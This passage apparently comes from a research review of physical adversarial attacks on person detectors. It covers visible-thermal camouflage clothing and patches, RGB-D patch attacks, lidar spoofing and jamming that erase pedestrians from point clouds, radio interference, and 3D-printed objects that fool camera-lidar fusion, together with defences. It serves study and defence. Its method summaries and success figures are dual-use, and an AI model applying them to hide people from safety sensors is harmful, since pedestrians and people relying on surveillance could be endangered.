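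Having to fool both cameras can seriously hinder an attacker. *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) attacked a mid-fusion detector with an average precision of 94.4% on the paper's surveillance images. A pattern that changed only the visible image lowered this by 11.2 points, and one that changed only the thermal image lowered it by 13.5. A pattern that changed both lowered it by 82.3 points, more than three times the sum of the other two losses. On street scenes, where the detector started at 76.3%, the corresponding losses were 7.4, 11.6 and 56.8 points.

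These figures are good evidence that one intact image can make up for a disturbed one. But they come from a single detector, and other fused models may depend more heavily on one sensor. In the heat-lamp simulations by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, disturbing the thermal image alone eliminated nearly all of an early-fusion model's accuracy on pedestrians.

If separate detectors process the visible and thermal images, the attacker has to fool both only when a detection by either one is enough to raise the alarm. A single network that combines the images may be easier to fool, because the attack succeeds whenever that network misses the person, even if a detector using just one of the images would still find them.

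### Early attempts, from 2022 to 2023

The first designs placed the two patterns side by side. One from 2022 paired a printed patch with a thermal patch made of materials that emit different amounts of heat. Kim and colleagues describe it as large and cumbersome, because using two patches doubled the area and the thermal one contained metal. When they tested it at the same size as their own pattern, it lowered average precision by only 30.6 points. It had to be twice as tall and twice as wide to lower precision by about 80 points.

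Their coating avoided this by covering parts of the print with a transparent film that emits little heat, so both patterns could share the same area. The film let through only about 70% of visible light and had a metallic tint, which weakened the print underneath. It could produce only three levels of brightness in the thermal image, but in simulation, ten levels would have increased the loss of average precision only from 82.3 to 87.0 points.

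The team had a tailor make a full suit. They filmed its wearer in 30 videos with 5,400 frames, turning on the spot 6.5 metres away and standing 6 to 12 metres away. The suit hid the wearer from several sides, which a flat patch can't do. But the researchers designed and tested it against only one mid-fusion detector, so their results don't show how other types of fusion would perform.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, optimised only the shape of the patch. Pale insulating material looks light in the colour image and cold in the thermal image, and its outline is the same in both. The team attacked two separate detectors, one for each camera, and counted a success only if both missed the person.

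This was a black-box attack. For each camera, the program calculated how far a candidate shape had come towards hiding the person:

progress = (original score − current score) / (original score − threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and both detectors originally gave the person 0.9. If a shape lowers the visible score to 0.6 and the thermal score to 0.8, its progress toward the threshold is 0.75 on the visible camera and 0.25 on the thermal one. The program rated the shape by the lower figure, 0.25, because the attack fails if either detector still finds the person. Using the sum of the two figures instead reduced the success rate from 73.33% to 50.83%.

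The 73.33% success rate is the simulated result against a pair of YOLOv3 detectors. Against a pair of Faster R-CNN detectors, the rate was 69.17%. Ordinary shapes such as circles and squares, with the same size and position, succeeded in an average of 5.23% of cases against YOLOv3, so the optimised outline made a large difference.

However, the test used only 120 images, chosen because the detectors recognised the people in them with high confidence. The program also designed the shape for a given pedestrian. In physical tests, the patches hid a standing person facing the cameras at 4 metres in 73.5% of frames. The rate fell to 46.5% when the camera was 30 degrees to one side, to 61.5% when the person sat down and to 57.0% outdoors. The detection threshold was 0.7, which favours the attacker.

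In *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, Hu and Shi (2023) objected that a plain white patch is too weak against a colour camera. They optimised a shape against a thermal detector, then filled it with a coloured pattern optimised against a visible-light detector. Their patch was still flat, so it had to face the cameras.

### Clothing designed for both cameras

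Zhu and colleagues presented their visible-thermal clothing at CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference. They built 3D models of people and clothes with both a visible and a thermal surface, so they could simulate the wearer from every side. They then inserted these figures into 500 pairs of street images.

Their solution to the conflict between ink and thermal material was to keep the two apart. Each small area of the garment is either printed or covered with a thermal material, never both. A printed area can have any colour, but its thermal brightness depends on the wearer's body heat. A covered area has a fixed colour and a fixed thermal brightness. Every area used for the thermal pattern is therefore lost to the printed one, and the program has to choose the colours and the division of the surface together. In simplified form, the objective is:

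minimise over *p*: E<sub>*t* ~ *T*</sub> [ *s*( *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*), *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) ) ]

Here *p* describes the whole garment, *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) and *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) are the visible and thermal images of its wearer from the same simulated view *t*, and *s* is the detector's score for the wearer based on both images. E is again the average over the range of views *T*.

The main targets were three fusion detectors (early, mid and late), all from the group that derived the Bayes rule for late fusion, and an independent pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera. The main attacks were white-box. A person counted as missed if no box with a score of at least 0.6 overlapped sufficiently with their true position.

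For the physical test, five volunteers walked in groups, some in the optimised clothing and others in ordinary clothes or clothes with a random visible-thermal pattern. The team filmed them indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers took 5,220 pairs of images from the resulting 116 videos. The table gives the percentage of people missed.

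| Detector | Simulated, random pattern | Simulated, optimised | Physical, ordinary clothes | Physical, random pattern | Physical, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.6 | 100.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Mid fusion | 12.0 | 100.0 | 19.6 | 21.5 | 76.5 |
| Late fusion | 3.4 | 99.8 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| Independent pair, visible detector | 0.2 | 98.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| Independent pair, thermal detector | 0.6 | 99.4 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 64.4 |

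The average success rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% in the physical test. In the same simulation, the side-by-side patch, the coating and the unified patch reached at most 37.2% against any detector. That comparison puts the two flat patches at a disadvantage because it includes views from the side and from behind.

In the physical test, the detectors missed people in randomly patterned clothes about as often as people in ordinary ones. The attack therefore depended on optimising the pattern, not just on covering parts of the body with thermal material. This was less clear in the thermal-only studies, where random shapes often worked nearly as well as optimised ones.

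The detectors also missed 9.4% to 19.6% of people in ordinary clothing, compared with at most 0.4% in simulation, probably because the physical scenes included poor light and greater variety. Correcting for these misses makes the attack look weaker, but it still succeeded more than half the time against every detector. If the optimised clothing also hid everyone whom the detector would have missed anyway, it hid 69% of the remaining people from the early-fusion detector, 71% from the mid-fusion one and 75% from the late-fusion one, compared with 57% from the separate visible detector and 60% from the thermal one.

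The results also depend on how missed wearers are counted. The threshold of 0.6 is fairly high, so a system with a lower threshold might still report some of the wearers counted as missed. A wearer also counts as missed if the detector draws a box around only their legs and that box overlaps too little with the whole body. But the detectors scored pedestrians in unaltered images above 0.85, so the clothing had to lower the score considerably to count as successful.

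### Did both detectors miss the same person?

The averages of 99.6% and 71.0% count the two YOLOv11 detectors separately. But a system in which either detector can raise the alarm fails only if both miss the same person at the same moment. The physical results don't give this joint miss rate. With separate rates of 61.2% and 64.4%, it could be from 25.6%, if the misses overlapped as little as possible, to 61.2%, if the thermal detector missed everyone the visible one missed.

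Even the highest possible figure is below the 73.5% to 79.2% for the three fused detectors, which suggests that independent detectors with an "either sensor" rule are harder to fool. They were also harder to fool when Zhu and colleagues replaced their optimisation method with simpler ones. With the weakest of these, the simulated patterns fooled the visible YOLOv11 detector in 34.0% of cases and the thermal one in 22.6%, compared with 60.0% to 87.8% for the fused detectors.

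But the independent pair also uses a different, newer detector model, YOLOv11, which may be more resistant than the models inside the fused systems. To isolate the effect of fusion, researchers would have to build all four arrangements from the same model, train them on the same images and count joint misses for the independent pair.

Independent detectors can also be fooled. In the 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, the patches fooled both detectors at once in most cases, but those detectors were older and the people mostly faced the cameras.

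### How well patterns transfer

Zhu and colleagues also tested each pattern against detectors it was not optimised for, including four models never used for optimisation: RPN-E (early fusion), AR-CNN (mid fusion), RPN-L (late fusion) and an independent pair of Deformable DETR detectors. The table gives simulated success rates in per cent. Each column is a pattern, named after the detector it was optimised on; the last was optimised on the four main targets together.

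| Tested on | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11 pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, main target | 100.0 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 99.8 |
| Mid fusion, main target | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 |
| Late fusion, main target | 11.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 99.4 |
| YOLOv11 pair, main target | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| RPN-E, early fusion | 95.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
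| AR-CNN, mid fusion | 67.8 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
| RPN-L, late fusion | 96.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
| Deformable DETR pair, independent | 48.6 | 70.6 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 99.0 |

Using two independent detectors did not reliably stop patterns optimised on a single fused detector. Three such patterns fooled the YOLOv11 pair in only 0.4% to 1.0% of cases, no better than random patterns. But the same patterns fooled the Deformable DETR pair in 48.6% to 91.8% of cases, although its two detectors were just as separate.

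The two late-fusion detectors show a similar contrast. The pattern optimised on the early-fusion detector succeeded against one in 11.2% of cases and against the other in 96.2%. For these patterns, the particular detector mattered at least as much as when it combined the images. An installer can't assume that a system is safe from patterns optimised on another detector just because its own two detectors are independent.

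The study does not define success against an independent pair of detectors in this test. It gives only one figure for each pair, which could be the joint rate, meaning how often both detectors missed the person. The 98.4% for the YOLOv11 pattern is consistent with this, since the separate rates of 98.8% and 99.4% put the joint rate between 98.2% and 98.8%. If the figures are joint rates, a low one means that at least one detector usually still found the person. One detector could still have missed the person often, which would matter in a system where both must agree.

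An attacker can also prepare for several systems at once. The pattern optimised on all four main targets hid wearers from each of them in at least 96.2% of cases. Against four models not used in the optimisation, it succeeded in 76.4% (AR-CNN) to 99.0% of cases. Someone who doesn't know which type of fusion a system uses could still have a good chance of fooling it, at least in simulation.

### Defences and later tests

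The same study tested eight defences, and the attack still succeeded in at least 70% of cases. Five were general methods, including adversarial training and image compression, and three were designed for attacks on object detectors. The 70% figure must come from simulation, because the physical success rates against the independent detectors were below 70% even without a defence.

Other visible-thermal attacks lost more of their effect. Adversarial training reduced the unified patch's success rate in simulation from 73.33% to 50.00%. Neither figure measures how well a defence would work against an attacker who knows about it and optimises a new pattern.

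Earlier patches also did much worse when other researchers tested them. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the clothing) compared several on three visible-infrared detectors. On night-time images of pedestrians, the unified patch succeeded in 16.3% to 23.6% of cases, the patch by Hu and Shi in about 20%, and the heat-absorbing print from *CDUPatch* in 18.1% to 31.3%. The team had optimised all the patches on one of the three detectors, so transfer between detectors alone does not explain the low rates. Success rates for these patches depend a lot on the detector, the images and how researchers reproduce the attack.

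The team's own attack reached 57.3% to 73.6% on the same images, but it altered the infrared image as well as adding a patch. Its software cut the person out of the infrared image, filled the gap with background and pasted the person back slightly to one side, so the person appeared in different places in the visible and infrared images. In a separate test on drone images of vehicles, adding this shift to a camouflaged patch raised the attack's success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%.

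This shows how much the detectors depend on good registration. The researchers compare the shift to the misalignment that can occur when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. But they produced the shift digitally, and clothing alone can't move its wearer's thermal image. The result is relevant to badly synchronised cameras, but it doesn't show that a better patch could have the same effect in the real world.

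Another practical limit is that most patterns are conspicuous. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer turns on a heating layer. Within 50 seconds, a printed pattern becomes visible and warm shapes appear in the thermal image. The wearer can therefore look ordinary until shortly before entering a camera's view.

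The paper reports a physical success rate above 80%, but its main text gives example images instead of counts for each scene. In simulation, the patterns hid 38.4% to 54.4% of people from visible detectors on one dataset and 80.2% to 88.6% from infrared detectors on another. Because the two tests used different people, we can't tell from them how often both detectors would miss the same person. In the physical examples, the shirt hid its wearer at viewing angles within 35 degrees and distances up to 30 metres. Farther away, the visible detector began to find the wearer again while the infrared detector still failed, so a system that needs a detection from only one of them would have found the wearer again.

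### From single images to installed systems

None of these studies attacked a commercial product. In the CVPR test, Zhu and colleagues recorded the visible images with a phone and the thermal ones with a separate camera, then ran research detectors on them whose internals they knew. A real installation would have its own cameras, training data and thresholds, which could make it more or less resistant to the attack.

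The physical test was also less varied than the number of images suggests. Each video provided about 45 image pairs, taken one second apart, and neighbouring pairs often show the same person in nearly the same pose and light. Five volunteers are too few to show how well the clothing works across different builds and ways of moving.

An attack's success rate on single images also differs from its chance of getting a person past a camera. If each image had a 71% chance of a miss and the misses were independent, a person would go undetected through ten images in a row only about 3% of the time. But viewing angle, distance and light change gradually, so a wearer missed in one image will often be missed in the next, and the true chance could be much higher. For an alarm or an automatic brake, a more useful test would measure how long a moving person stays undetected and, with independent detectors,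 how long both miss the person at the same time.

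## Are depth sensors and lidar harder to fool?

Depth sensors and lidar are much harder to fool with clothing than colour cameras, because a printed pattern changes a person's colours but not their distance from the sensor. However, an attacker with the right equipment can remove a person from lidar data, and researchers have done this on a test road with a car moving at 60 km/h. Combining a depth sensor with a colour camera gives less protection than using depth alone, because the combined network can rely on colour.

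### Why a printed pattern doesn't change the distance

Lidar and time-of-flight depth cameras calculate distance from the time their own light takes to return:

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the light returns. Light reflected by a person 5 metres away returns after about 33 nanoseconds, whatever is on the person's shirt. Ink can change how much light returns, which matters at long range, but it doesn't change when the light arrives. A detector that receives only distances therefore gets nearly the same body-shaped surface with or without the pattern. To change that surface, the person would have to wear something bulky, carry a large object or take up an unusual posture.

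Stereo depth is a partial exception because the software calculates it from the shift of each visible detail between two ordinary images:

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *s*

*Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing of the two cameras and *s* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 5 centimetres apart, a shirt 3 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the shirt has regular stripes, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour. A mistake of 5 pixels would put that part of the shirt at 6 metres or 2 metres. However, varied patterns usually make matching easier, so clothing designed to fool a colour detector won't necessarily disturb stereo depth.

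### Colour and depth in one model

The best direct comparison of colour and depth comes from object recognition, where a model names the object in an image rather than locating people. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) studied a model that processes colour (red, green and blue, or RGB) and depth (D) in separate branches and combines their features. They used one dataset of 300 household objects and another of objects in cluttered indoor scenes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images in per cent.

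| Input | Household objects | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 95.04 | 91.51 |
| Colour only | 88.70 | 87.02 |
| Depth only | 82.03 | 40.35 |

Depth improved accuracy when added to colour but did poorly alone, especially in the cluttered scenes. Many objects in those scenes have almost the same shape, such as a ball and an orange, or a tissue box and a cereal box. People have a more distinctive shape, so a person detector might lose less accuracy without colour, but these figures don't measure how much.

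The team then altered the images digitally. Small changes to the colour image alone reduced the combined model's accuracy to zero. Changes to the depth image had to be larger to do the same. The team also added patches to the colour image. These are closer to what someone could print, and the combined model was almost as vulnerable to them as a model that used only colour.

Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the networks by scoring how similarly different layers represented the same images. They found that the layers of the depth branch resembled one another more than those of the colour branch did. They think the depth branch learns a simpler function, whose output changes more gradually when the input changes. This fits the results, but the similarity scores don't prove that it is the cause.

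The comparison also understates the practical advantage of depth, because it treats depth pixels as being as easy to change as colour pixels. An attacker can change colours with a printer but has to build a physical shape to change depth. The researchers left depth out of their patch attacks for this reason. However, they optimised a separate patch for each image, which is the worst case for the defender and harder to achieve with a single printed object.

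Their defence rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. For each type of object, it averages the combined colour and depth features of the training images. When a new image arrives, the model predicts a type, and the defence measures how far the image's features are from that type's average:

*E*(*x*) = ‖ *R*(*x*) − *C*<sub>*k*</sub> ‖

Here *R*(*x*) is the list of features for image *x*, *k* is the predicted type and *C*<sub>*k*</sub> is that type's average. If the distance *E* exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image. The team set the threshold so that the system would reject 10% of unaltered images.

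When an attacker knew about the defence and tried to stay below its threshold, accuracy fell more slowly than it did without the defence or with adversarial training. It still reached zero when the attacker could make large enough changes to the whole image. Larger patches also weakened the defence, because they moved the features close to the average for a wrong type.

These accuracy figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer. That is reasonable for a system that can request another image, but a person detector that rejects an image still hasn't found the person. A robot could treat every rejection as a possible person and stop, but at this threshold it would also stop for a tenth of ordinary images. A detector also has to handle varied backgrounds, which have no typical appearance for the defence to compare them with. The defence would therefore need testing on people before anyone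 could rely on it in a person detector.

### How a laser can hide a person from lidar

A lidar records each returning laser pulse as a point, but it can't easily distinguish its own pulses from similar ones sent by someone else. An attacker can therefore send false returns, which can create an object that isn't there or move points away from a real one. An attacker can also flood the receiver with pulses so that the real returns are lost among them.

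Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, simulated the first method on recorded street scenes. Many lidars keep only the strongest return from each direction. If a stronger false return appears to come from behind a pedestrian, the lidar records that point instead of the one on the pedestrian's body. With up to 200 false points, the attack reduced the share of pedestrians detected by PointRCNN and Point-GNN to less than 25%.

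Ten false points had little effect on Point-GNN, whose average precision for pedestrians of moderate difficulty fell from 70.34% to 70.25%, but they reduced PointRCNN's from 54.88% to 42.96%. With 200 points, average precision fell to 26.64% for Point-GNN and 19.02% for PointRCNN. The attack was weaker at short range, where a person returns more points and the attacker has to displace more of them.

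*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that removed real people from the data of a Velodyne VLP-16, an older rotating lidar. The sensor and its driving software discard very close points because they are often unreliable. The researchers sent the lidar strong false returns that appeared to come from within this discarded range. The lidar kept them instead of the weaker reflections from the pedestrian, and the software then discarded them as too close, leaving an empty area where the pedestrian was.

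In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary vehicle, 4 metres in front of the lidar, with the attack device 8 metres from the lidar. All the pedestrian's points disappeared while they were in the attacked area. In tests at distances of up to 10 metres, the attack weakened with distance and in daylight. The team also put the lidar on a small robot that moved towards a pedestrian at 0.1 metres per second. At least 90% of the pedestrian's points disappeared in 95.9% of cases, although imprecise aiming left some points in several scans.

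People are easier to remove from the data than cars because they are narrower. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the attack had to cover an angle of 8 degrees to remove all the points on the pedestrians tested, compared with 24 degrees for cars. One detector stopped finding pedestrians at 2 degrees and another at 3, when part of the body was still in the data.

### Do newer lidars resist these attacks?

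Both studies assumed an attacker who can predict when the lidar will fire. Many newer models make this harder. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so a false return sent at a planned moment appears at the wrong distance. In one lidar, the interval varied by up to 0.3 microseconds, which corresponds to 45 metres. With pulse fingerprinting, a form of pulse coding, the lidar sends pairs of pulses with a particular spacing and accepts only returns with the same spacing. Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

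*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on a range of older and newer lidars. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting both blocked the precisely timed attacks. Flooding the receiver with unsynchronised pulses still worked against several lidars with timing randomisation, because some of the attacker's pulses always arrived while the sensor was waiting for its own. It did little against the Hesai XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

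In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame the fingerprinting too. They used partial knowledge of the lidar's scan to send many more pulses in the directions they wanted to hide, making it more likely that some would match the expected spacing. The table shows the share of points each attack removed within the affected area. The 2.1% for the XT32 is the original 2023 result. When the 2025 team repeated the 2023 attack on both Hesai lidars with faster pulses, it removed at most 20% of the points, because the attacker's laser overheated.

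| Lidar | Protection | 2023 attack | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Neither feature | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 79.9% | Not tested |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 24.8% | Not tested |
| RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 2.1% | 96% |
| Hesai AT128 | Pulse fingerprinting | At most 20% | 100% |

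The low figure for the Helios is misleading because the attack covered only part of this lidar's unusually tall field of view. Near the centre, where road users usually appear, the Helios lost about as many points as the others. The L515 is a small depth camera rather than a car sensor, so the risk isn't limited to road vehicles.

The 2025 team also tested the attacks from the roadside as a car with a lidar drove towards a pedestrian. They used the original flooding attack on the Horizon and the adapted one on the AT128. The table compares the percentage of misses at 60 km/h with and without an attack, counting each successful attack as a miss.

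| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack can hide a pedestrian until it is too late to brake. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time, and without the attack, the detector rarely missed the pedestrian between 10 and 60 metres. For the AT128, the evidence is good only beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. In the last 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack, which suggests the two sets of runs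 aren't fully comparable.

Both studies still recommend newer lidars because these are harder to attack. Recent papers differ on how well the protections work because they consider different attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on lidar navigation, recommends randomised pulses as an effective defence against injected points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes that neither randomisation nor fingerprinting is enough to prevent missed pedestrians when an attacker floods the receiver.

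Adding more pulses to the fingerprint would make it harder to match, but lidar makers have to limit total laser power to protect people's eyes. If each measurement uses *N* pulses, each pulse can have only 1/*N* of the power, which cuts the range to roughly 1/√*N* of a single-pulse lidar's. A four-pulse fingerprint would therefore roughly halve the range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, kept two pulses but designed a lidar chip that varies their relative strength as well as their spacing. It should accept a pair of returns only if:

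|Δ*t*<sub>measured</sub> − Δ*t*<sub>sent</sub>| ≤ *τ* and |*r*<sub>measured</sub> − *r*<sub>sent</sub>| ≤ *ε*

Δ*t* is the spacing between the two pulses, *r* is the ratio of their strengths, and *τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. A dark or distant surface weakens both pulses by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. An attacker who matches the spacing by chance will usually get the ratio wrong.

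With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the new check preserved 73% of measurements during the flooding attack, compared with none without it. That may be enough to detect a person, since the detector in the Horizon test appeared to fail completely only after losing at least 95% of the person's points. But Nonaka and colleagues emulated the check on recorded data from two scans made at different laser strengths. They have not yet shown the chip running the check in real time, and they tested it only against the 2023 attack.

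### Radio interference

An attacker can also disturb a lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues did this to five commercial lidars. The sensor's internal wiring can pick up the interference like an antenna. Some signals distort the distance measurement directly. Others affect a temperature sensor or another internal monitor, so the lidar discards its data or shuts down as if it had a fault.

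In outdoor tests on a VLP-16, the interference hid a car from a lidar detector at up to 5.5 metres from the sensor. At 1 metre, the antenna could point up to 35 degrees to the side and still hide the car. When both vehicles were moving slowly, the attack succeeded in 87.2% of 500 scans. The tests didn't include pedestrians, but erasing points should work on any object, and people return fewer points than cars.

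Weak interference was much less harmful. It caused distance errors of up to 10 centimetres. When the team added errors of this size to recorded data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision for cars. Shielding and filters could reduce the interference, at additional cost. The shutdown attack worked only within half a metre, but the lidar stayed off until someone restarted it. A robot that stops whenever its lidar fails would avoid a collision, but an attacker could use this behaviour to keep it from working.

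### What the attacker has to do

Most lidar attacks need active equipment close to the sensor or pointed at it, whereas a patterned shirt needs no power, aiming or knowledge of where the cameras are, and can affect several cameras at once. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction as the main difficulties of injecting false points, and describes such attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles. Flooding the receiver removes most of the timing problem, but the attacker still has to keep the laser on the sensor.

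The 2025 road tests show that a well-equipped team can track a fast car from about 110 metres, though the researchers describe their system as costly. A fixed lidar on a building would be an easier target because it doesn't move. Electromagnetic interference is cheaper. Jin and colleagues removed points with equipment costing under 200 dollars, but had to be within a few metres of the sensor.

Neither method requires access to the detection software. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, assumes a roadside attacker who knows only the sensor's published scan pattern. Many clothing attacks, by contrast, need the target detector or a similar one to optimise the design. A roadside laser can also hide a pedestrian who is unaware of it, whereas an adversarial shirt hides only its wearer.

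Some attacks on lidar are passive and need no laser or radio equipment. Hau and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the car from lidar detectors with an 80% success rate. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, such objects affect only a small area, and how well they work depends on the particular detector. Mirrors can redirect a lidar's own light, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies their use to deceive self-driving cars. Both would be harder to wear than a shirt.

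Active attacks are often easier to detect than patterned clothing. Flooding leaves a region of randomly scattered points, which rarely occurs in normal use, and the 2022 attack leaves a gap. Cao and colleagues developed a check based on the points' horizontal angles that detected every attack in their tests and almost never gave a false alarm. Detecting an attack doesn't reveal the missing person, but it gives a vehicle or robot a reason to slow down. A camera detector that misses someone in a patterned shirt usually gives no such warning.

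### When distance sensors miss people without an attack

Lidar detectors miss many people even in ordinary conditions. In the road tests with no attack and a clear view, the detector used with the AT128 missed the pedestrian about half the time between 10 and 40 metres. One reason is that a person returns few points, and the number falls quickly with distance.

The VLP-16 lidar takes measurements 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and about 2 degrees apart vertically. At 10 metres, the points are about 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres apart vertically. A standing person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would return roughly 70 points at that distance, and between 5 and 10 at 30 metres. Someone lying on the ground may be only 30 centimetres high, so at 10 metres only one scan line, or none, might cross the body. Lidars with 64 or 128 lines leave much smaller gaps, but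 the number of points still falls with distance.

A detector can compensate for removed points by accepting objects with very few points, but this makes it easier to fool with fake objects. Sato and colleagues found that detectors trained on two of their five datasets could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. They were better at finding cars under a removal attack but much more likely to report a car that an attacker had injected. The same trade-off probably applies to detecting people.

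Dark surfaces reduce the range because they reflect less light. For a surface wider than the laser beam, the strength of the return is proportional to:

*ρ* / *d*<sup>2</sup>

Here *ρ* is the share of light the surface reflects and *d* is its distance. A surface that reflects 10% of the light should therefore give the same return at 40 metres as one that reflects 90% does at 120 metres. Nonaka and colleagues measured maximum ranges of about 50 and 120 metres for such surfaces with their prototype, close to this estimate. The range for clothing depends on how dark it is in the laser's infrared light, which can differ from how dark it looks.

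Shiny and transparent surfaces also cause errors. A mirror or polished metal panel can reflect the beam away from the sensor, so that it records nothing, or onto another object, which then appears in the wrong place. Glass may let the beam through, reflect it or both, so a person behind a glass door may not appear in the data. These surfaces also cause problems for depth cameras that project their own light. Stereo cameras can register a reflection as a real object, and they measure depth poorly on plain surfaces, which lack detail to match.

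Dust and steam scatter light back before it reaches the person. If the sensor keeps only the strongest return, a dense cloud can replace the person in the data. Some lidars can record two returns from each pulse, which helps if enough light passes through the cloud and back. In very thick steam, the person may produce no measurable return.

A person standing very close to a rotating lidar could also disappear from the data without any attack, because manufacturers of the models that Cao and colleagues surveyed recommend ignoring points closer than 40 to 100 centimetres, depending on the model. Such a lidar needs another sensor to cover the area right next to a robot. Some safety sensors stop a machine for any nearby object without needing to recognise a person, but they still need to receive a signal from the body.

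## Does camera-lidar or camera-radar fusion stop the attack?

Adding lidar or radar to a camera doesn't reliably stop an attack. Researchers have hidden road objects from camera-lidar systems with a single 3D-printed object that misleads both sensors. They have also fooled learned fusion models by disturbing only the camera or only the lidar. Most of these tests used cars, traffic cones or other road objects. The few results for pedestrians are also worrying, but they all come from models built for self-driving cars.

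### One object that misleads both sensors

To fool a camera and a lidar together, an attacker must change both kinds of data. Stickers barely affect lidar data, so in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed an object's shape instead. They used a program to slightly dent the surface of a digital model of an ordinary road object, such as a traffic cone.

A dent changes the point cloud and the image together. Suppose part of a cone's surface moves 3 centimetres inward and tilts. Laser pulses that hit this part travel farther, so the lidar records its points about 3 centimetres farther away. The tilt also changes how much light the part receives and therefore how bright it looks to the camera. If a matt surface faces the sun and then tilts 40 degrees away, it becomes about a quarter darker. In simplified form, the program's objective is:

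minimise over *S*: E<sub>*t* ~ *T*</sub> [ *s*<sub>cam</sub>( *t*(*S*) ) + *s*<sub>lid</sub>( *t*(*S*) ) ], with no part of *S* moving more than *ε*

Here *S* is the object's shape, *t* is a simulated position and rotation from the range *T*, and *s*<sub>cam</sub> and *s*<sub>lid</sub> are the two detectors' confidence scores for the object. The limit *ε* keeps the object looking like a worn version of the original.

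Lidar detectors make this search difficult because many divide space into small cells and calculate, for example, how many points each cell contains. A tiny change in shape usually leaves the count the same and occasionally changes it by one, so the count doesn't show which change would help. The team solved this by replacing the abrupt step with a steep but smooth curve.

The team attacked detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both systems run separate camera and lidar networks and combine the results by fixed rules, so they come close to the independent channels described earlier. The team counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object. The success rate is therefore a joint miss rate, which the physical test of visible-thermal clothing lacked.

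In 100 recorded street scenes, the networks never detected the altered cone or an altered bench. They missed an altered child-sized toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of networks. They had detected all the unaltered objects. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the effect came from the optimisation and not just from an unusual shape.

These results come from objects inserted digitally into recorded data, and there is less physical evidence. In a full-size test with lidar only, the network detected a plain cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered one in 1 of 108. To test both sensors, the team built a miniature road and printed the cone at about one-seventh of its real size. The networks detected the plain cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered cone at 2.

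The attack was white-box, but altered toy cars also succeeded about 75% of the time against pairs of networks they weren't optimised for. The study didn't test people or fusion inside a learned network. This method would be awkward for hiding a person. The program can reshape a rigid cone, but a person would have to wear or carry something stiff and large enough to change how their whole body appears.

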